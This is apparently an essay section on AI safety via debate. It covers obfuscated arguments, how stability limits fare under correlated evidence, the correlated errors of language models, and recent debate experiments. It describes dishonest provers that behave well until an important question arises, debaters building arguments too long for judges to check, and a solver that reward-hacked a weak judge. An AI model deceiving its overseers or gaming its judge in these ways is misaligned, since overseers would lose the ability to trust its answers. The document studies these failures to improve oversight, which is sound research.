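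*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note from August 2026, calculates how much harm a shared blind spot could do to the majority vote in the 2025 theorem. If a hidden fault makes all the pieces of evidence wrong together 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong just as often, and testing the pieces one by one does not reveal the shared fault.

The note also gives a limit that applies to weaker connections. If each piece is wrong with probability p, less than one half, and any two errors have correlation c, a majority of a very large number of pieces is wrong with probability at most

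cp(1 − p) / (cp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²).

With p at 5 per cent and c at 0.1, the limit is 2.3 per cent, whereas with independent errors it would be practically zero. The worst case is a fault that spoils just enough pieces to tip the vote, although the note presents it as a hidden fault that spoils everything. With the same p and c, a fault that spoiled every piece could occur only about 0.5 per cent of the time. A bias that affects slightly more than half of a literature can therefore be more dangerous than one that affects all of it, and the unaffected studies would make the literature look healthily varied.

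The July revision had already dropped the theorem the note criticises, so the calculation doesn't threaten stability as the paper now defines it. The calculation still applies to any rule that treats a majority of studies as settling a question. The note proposes estimating the correlation from earlier debates with the same prover and refusing to trust a vote when the limit is too high. This would require earlier questions whose answers people now know. The note also acknowledges that a dishonest prover could behave well until an important question came up.

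### Debates about physics

The best evidence about real arguments still comes from Barnes and Christiano, who had people debate physics questions before human judges. The questions included ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

The honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano drew two of them as trees, with each claim branching into the claims that support it. There were already about thirty claims with less than half of each tree filled in. The two sides differed very little at the bottom, where a judge would have to decide. The largest gap was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.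 In another honest argument, about three icebergs, it took more than twenty claims to reach the bottom of just one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined one particular claim, because nobody had worked out which passages from Wikipedia could support it.

These trees were delicate in the sense used in the two-class hope. Suppose that an argument depends on all fifty of its bottom claims and that a judge is 99 per cent sure of each. The estimator can then raise the doubt about the conclusion to 50 per cent. Physics is an empirical science, but solving these puzzles means working out what follows from known laws in an unusual situation, so they are more like proofs than questions about a drug. Physics therefore contains questions of both classes. The answers might have had more redundant support if the debaters could have built a small track or floated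 some ice and shown the judge several results, but they had only words and quotations.

Barnes and Christiano also explained why an expert's argument can be long even when the expert is sure of the answer. An expert uses concepts that shorten the reasoning, and may trust them because of experience rather than argument. Someone without those concepts needs every step spelled out. They thought that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident about far more questions than they could settle to that level of confidence with a written argument that a layperson could check.

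They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it if there were one. The argument must therefore be small, or stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have neither kind of argument.

### Could the honest side have argued differently?

In 2025 Barnes returned to these debates in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She admired the new proofs but did not think they should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She saw two broad reasons for hope.

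The first was that obfuscation might rarely matter in practice. It might be hard to build an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary claim, or a debater who knows an answer might usually be able to find a compact, stable argument for it. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest players in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

But she found it easy to think of counterexamples. One, which she credited to Christiano, is a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated texts. It might know what a sentence means from a vast number of faint regularities in how people use the words. Losing a few of these regularities would change nothing, so the knowledge is redundant. But no person could judge most of them, and no short list of them would establish the meaning. Barnes said that stability and compactness trade off against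 each other, and that what matters is how quickly exploring an argument reveals which debater is dishonest.

She also hoped for a protocol that could detect whether a debate follows the structure of what the debaters understand. A debater who knows number theory can quickly see whether a proposed lemma about prime numbers is right, but can't see which range of numbers contains a hidden factor. A protocol that detected this difference could accept some long chains of reasoning. Prover-estimator debate isn't designed to do this, and Barnes did not think it solved her original examples.

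Barnes also pointed out that the 2025 definition of stability ruled out every proof that needs all its steps. The 2026 definition allows arguments like the physics trees, but with dozens of necessary claims, they would still require too many resources to be useful.

Irving agreed with Barnes's account of the two hopes. He wanted to exclude artificial redundancy by requiring the honest AI to know the answers to its own subclaims. A straight line has this kind of redundancy. Its height at 0 is twice its height at 1 minus its height at 2, and any other pair of points would also give the height at 0, so a hundred points provide thousands of ways to work out one number. Mathematicians can turn a yes-or-no problem into a more complicated formula with the same kind of redundancy. But finding the formula's value at a new point can require solving the original problem for every possible input, so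 the honest AI wouldn't know the answers.

In science, the same condition limits a prover to evidence that exists or that it can predict. A prover could list fifty experiments that would each help settle whether a drug works. But if nobody has run them and the prover can't predict their results, it can't tell which subclaims about those results are true, so it can't use the experiments as evidence yet. A question can therefore become easier to debate after researchers have done more work on it, even if its answer never changes.

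Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, offered a test case where it is hard to picture what independent evidence would be. Two debaters can see a proof in a textbook, but the judge cannot. They debate whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. If the dishonest debater suggests a different but valid proof, having a mathematician check it won't expose the lie, since a theorem may have several valid proofs. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is natural or clear enough for a textbook. Pfau meant this as a stand-in for research advice in general, such as which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol.

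An honest adviser could give several reasons for choosing an experiment, such as that it is cheap, that it might distinguish two theories, or that similar experiments have worked before. But each reason can be true even if the advice is bad. The reasons have to be weighed against one another, and there may be no agreed rule for doing that, but counting them would be a poor substitute. Research taste resembles the expert knowledge that Barnes and Christiano described, because a researcher may have learned it from hundreds of past projects without being able to cite each one.

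Barnes and Irving agreed that the dispute needs better experiments. Irving thought that most studies since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with a debate, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably, not merely whether they beat some other method by a statistically significant margin.

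### Do language models make the same mistakes?

If AI systems gather or judge the evidence, the lines of evidence may share those systems' errors. Five reports on a drug by five language models would be weaker evidence than five independent opinions if the models tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

They often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so models don't count as alike just because both answer correctly. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, so gains in accuracy don't necessarily make models better checks on one another.

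*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet for 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the fifteen was right. If fifteen models were each right 75 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

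Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions about future events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the correlations. Among human forecasters, such correlations are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for correlated methods, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

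Part of that correlation would exist even without shared misconceptions. If two forecasters both give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical, even if 70 per cent was the best estimate anyone could have made. People's errors may also be less correlated partly because each person's guesses are noisier. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much independent knowledge a group of people would add, but it still shows that asking the second and third models added little.

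Some questions have a wrong answer that nearly every model tends to give. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It has each model answer every question five times, counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, and compares this count with the number expected from other models' mistakes on the same questions. Agreement above that number suggests that the two models are unusually alike. The cause of the agreement matters less for a debate, because a common wrong answer can mislead both debaters even if their designs have little in common.

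Prover-estimator debate makes this problem harder to avoid. The estimator must be able to draw on what the prover knows, so developers would normally use two copies of one model, or two similar models. Such debaters are likely to share false beliefs. Two different models might share fewer, but one could hide more from the other.

The same difficulty arises if AI systems replace the human judge. Guan and Hou used stronger language models to judge the final subclaims in their experiment, and took a majority vote over several checks to reflect the stability requirement. Repeated checks can correct an occasional slip, but not a misreading that the judges share. They also don't reduce the number of subclaims that the prover's argument depends on, so they can't make an unstable argument stable.

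These measurements cover legal questions, forecasts and examinations, not the kind of evidence that scientists would use to settle a disputed claim. Some of the models are also old. GPT-4o, one of the three forecasters, is far behind the best models of late 2026. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 0.77 figure in a calculation about drug trials. But the results give good reason to test how often several AI opinions are wrong together before counting them as separate lines of evidence.

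### What newer debate experiments add

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological claims in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across the experiments.

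People chose the right statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, their accuracy did not improve. A weighted vote among several human judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though chance could explain the fall.

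This is encouraging for human oversight, especially since about half the judges, by design, started with a false belief about the general topic. But after a debate, individual judges were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time when choosing between two statements. That is far less reliable than Barnes asked for, and far below the 99 per cent confidence that the physics arguments often required. The debaters also did not divide their claims into subclaims, so the experiment can't show whether stable arguments for these claims exist.

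Carro and colleagues also found that discussion among similar judges can spread errors. In panels without diversity, judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In diverse panels, they gave it up more often when it was wrong. Votes taken after a discussion may therefore contain less independent information than the same number taken before it.

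*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success in mathematics, which counts as delicate under the two-class hope. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model to solve competition-style problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training went on. When the solver also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from the correct answers.

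This is consistent with the claim that proofs are unstable. The judge read each full solution and a single short criticism, so nobody had to search a large tree of subclaims for a flaw. A chain with few steps has a small ρ, and a wrong step in it is comparatively easy to point out. The experiment suggests that debate can work for delicate arguments when they are short.

It also showed that an honest solver can lose because of a judge's bias, even with an argument that is stable in theory. When critics could write as much as they liked, their criticisms grew longer and they won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, though such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a real mistake.

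Success may be harder to maintain as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four games that represent ways of overseeing AI. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the AI grew stronger.

### Which scientific questions are promising?

The same evidence can give a stable argument for one claim and an unstable one for another. Suppose that ten equally large trials each find that a treatment lowers blood pressure by 3 points, and that any flawed trial would have found no effect if it had been done properly. Seven trials would have to be flawed to bring the average below 1 point, so the claim that the treatment lowers blood pressure by at least 1 point has a ρ of 10/7, or about 1.4. Two flawed trials would bring the average below 2.5 points, so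 the claim that the effect is at least 2.5 points has a ρ of 5. One flawed trial would bring it below 2.8 points, so the claim that the effect is at least 2.8 points has a ρ of 10. These values don't yet count the conditions inside each trial.

This arithmetic and the cases in earlier sections support a rough ranking of questions. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured ρ for a sample of real scientific arguments.

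| Kind of question | Prospects for a stable argument | How a stable argument could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does something exist that several methods can detect? | Good, because one or two methods can fail without changing the answer | The methods use the same faulty sample or assumption |
| Is a large quantity or effect well above some limit? | Good, because many estimates would have to be wrong | Small errors all point the same way |
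| Does a much-studied treatment help on average? | Fairly good if most sound studies agree and each has few conditions | The studies compare the same unrepresentative people, or journals left out the failures |
| Will a model's prediction hold in the real world? | Mixed, because the core must be true as well as produce the result | Every model omits the same influence |
| What caused a single past event? | Often poor, because few traces survive and each needs much interpretation | The traces suffered the same damage |
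| Is a small effect positive, or is one treatment slightly better than another? | Poor, because a few mistakes would reverse the answer | A slight bias decides the result |
| What follows from a theory in a new situation? | Poor if the derivation is long | A wrong assumption about the situation enters every derivation |
| What should a researcher try next? | Unclear, because there may be no agreed way to combine the reasons | The reasons are true but don't make the advice good |

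The existence of molecules is about as favourable a case as science provides, because no single mistake could have overturned Perrin's conclusion. The claim that climate sensitivity is above 1.5 °C also looks promising, because there would have to be mistakes in all three main lines of evidence for it to be false. If each line were enough by itself and depended on six conditions, ρ would be 6. The upper limit on climate sensitivity would be harder to defend.

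A model's prediction needs two arguments, one for the core and one for what follows from it. Suppose a large and nearly unanimous body of observations supports the core, with a ρ of 2, and any of several ten-step derivations would establish the result. The total is 12, and 10 of that comes from the derivations, even though there are several of them. If a computer can check the derivations, the judge no longer has to doubt those ten steps, and only the argument for the core still needs a debate.

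Historical questions vary widely. Suppose three kinds of trace all point to one cause of a mass extinction, any two of them would be convincing, and a geologist needs eight steps to interpret each. Then ρ is 3/2 × 8, or 12. Reducing the interpretation of each trace to four steps would halve ρ, while adding a fourth trace that also needs eight steps, with any two still being enough, would lower it only to 10.7. For questions like this, a simpler method of dating or identifying a sample could improve stability more than another sample would.
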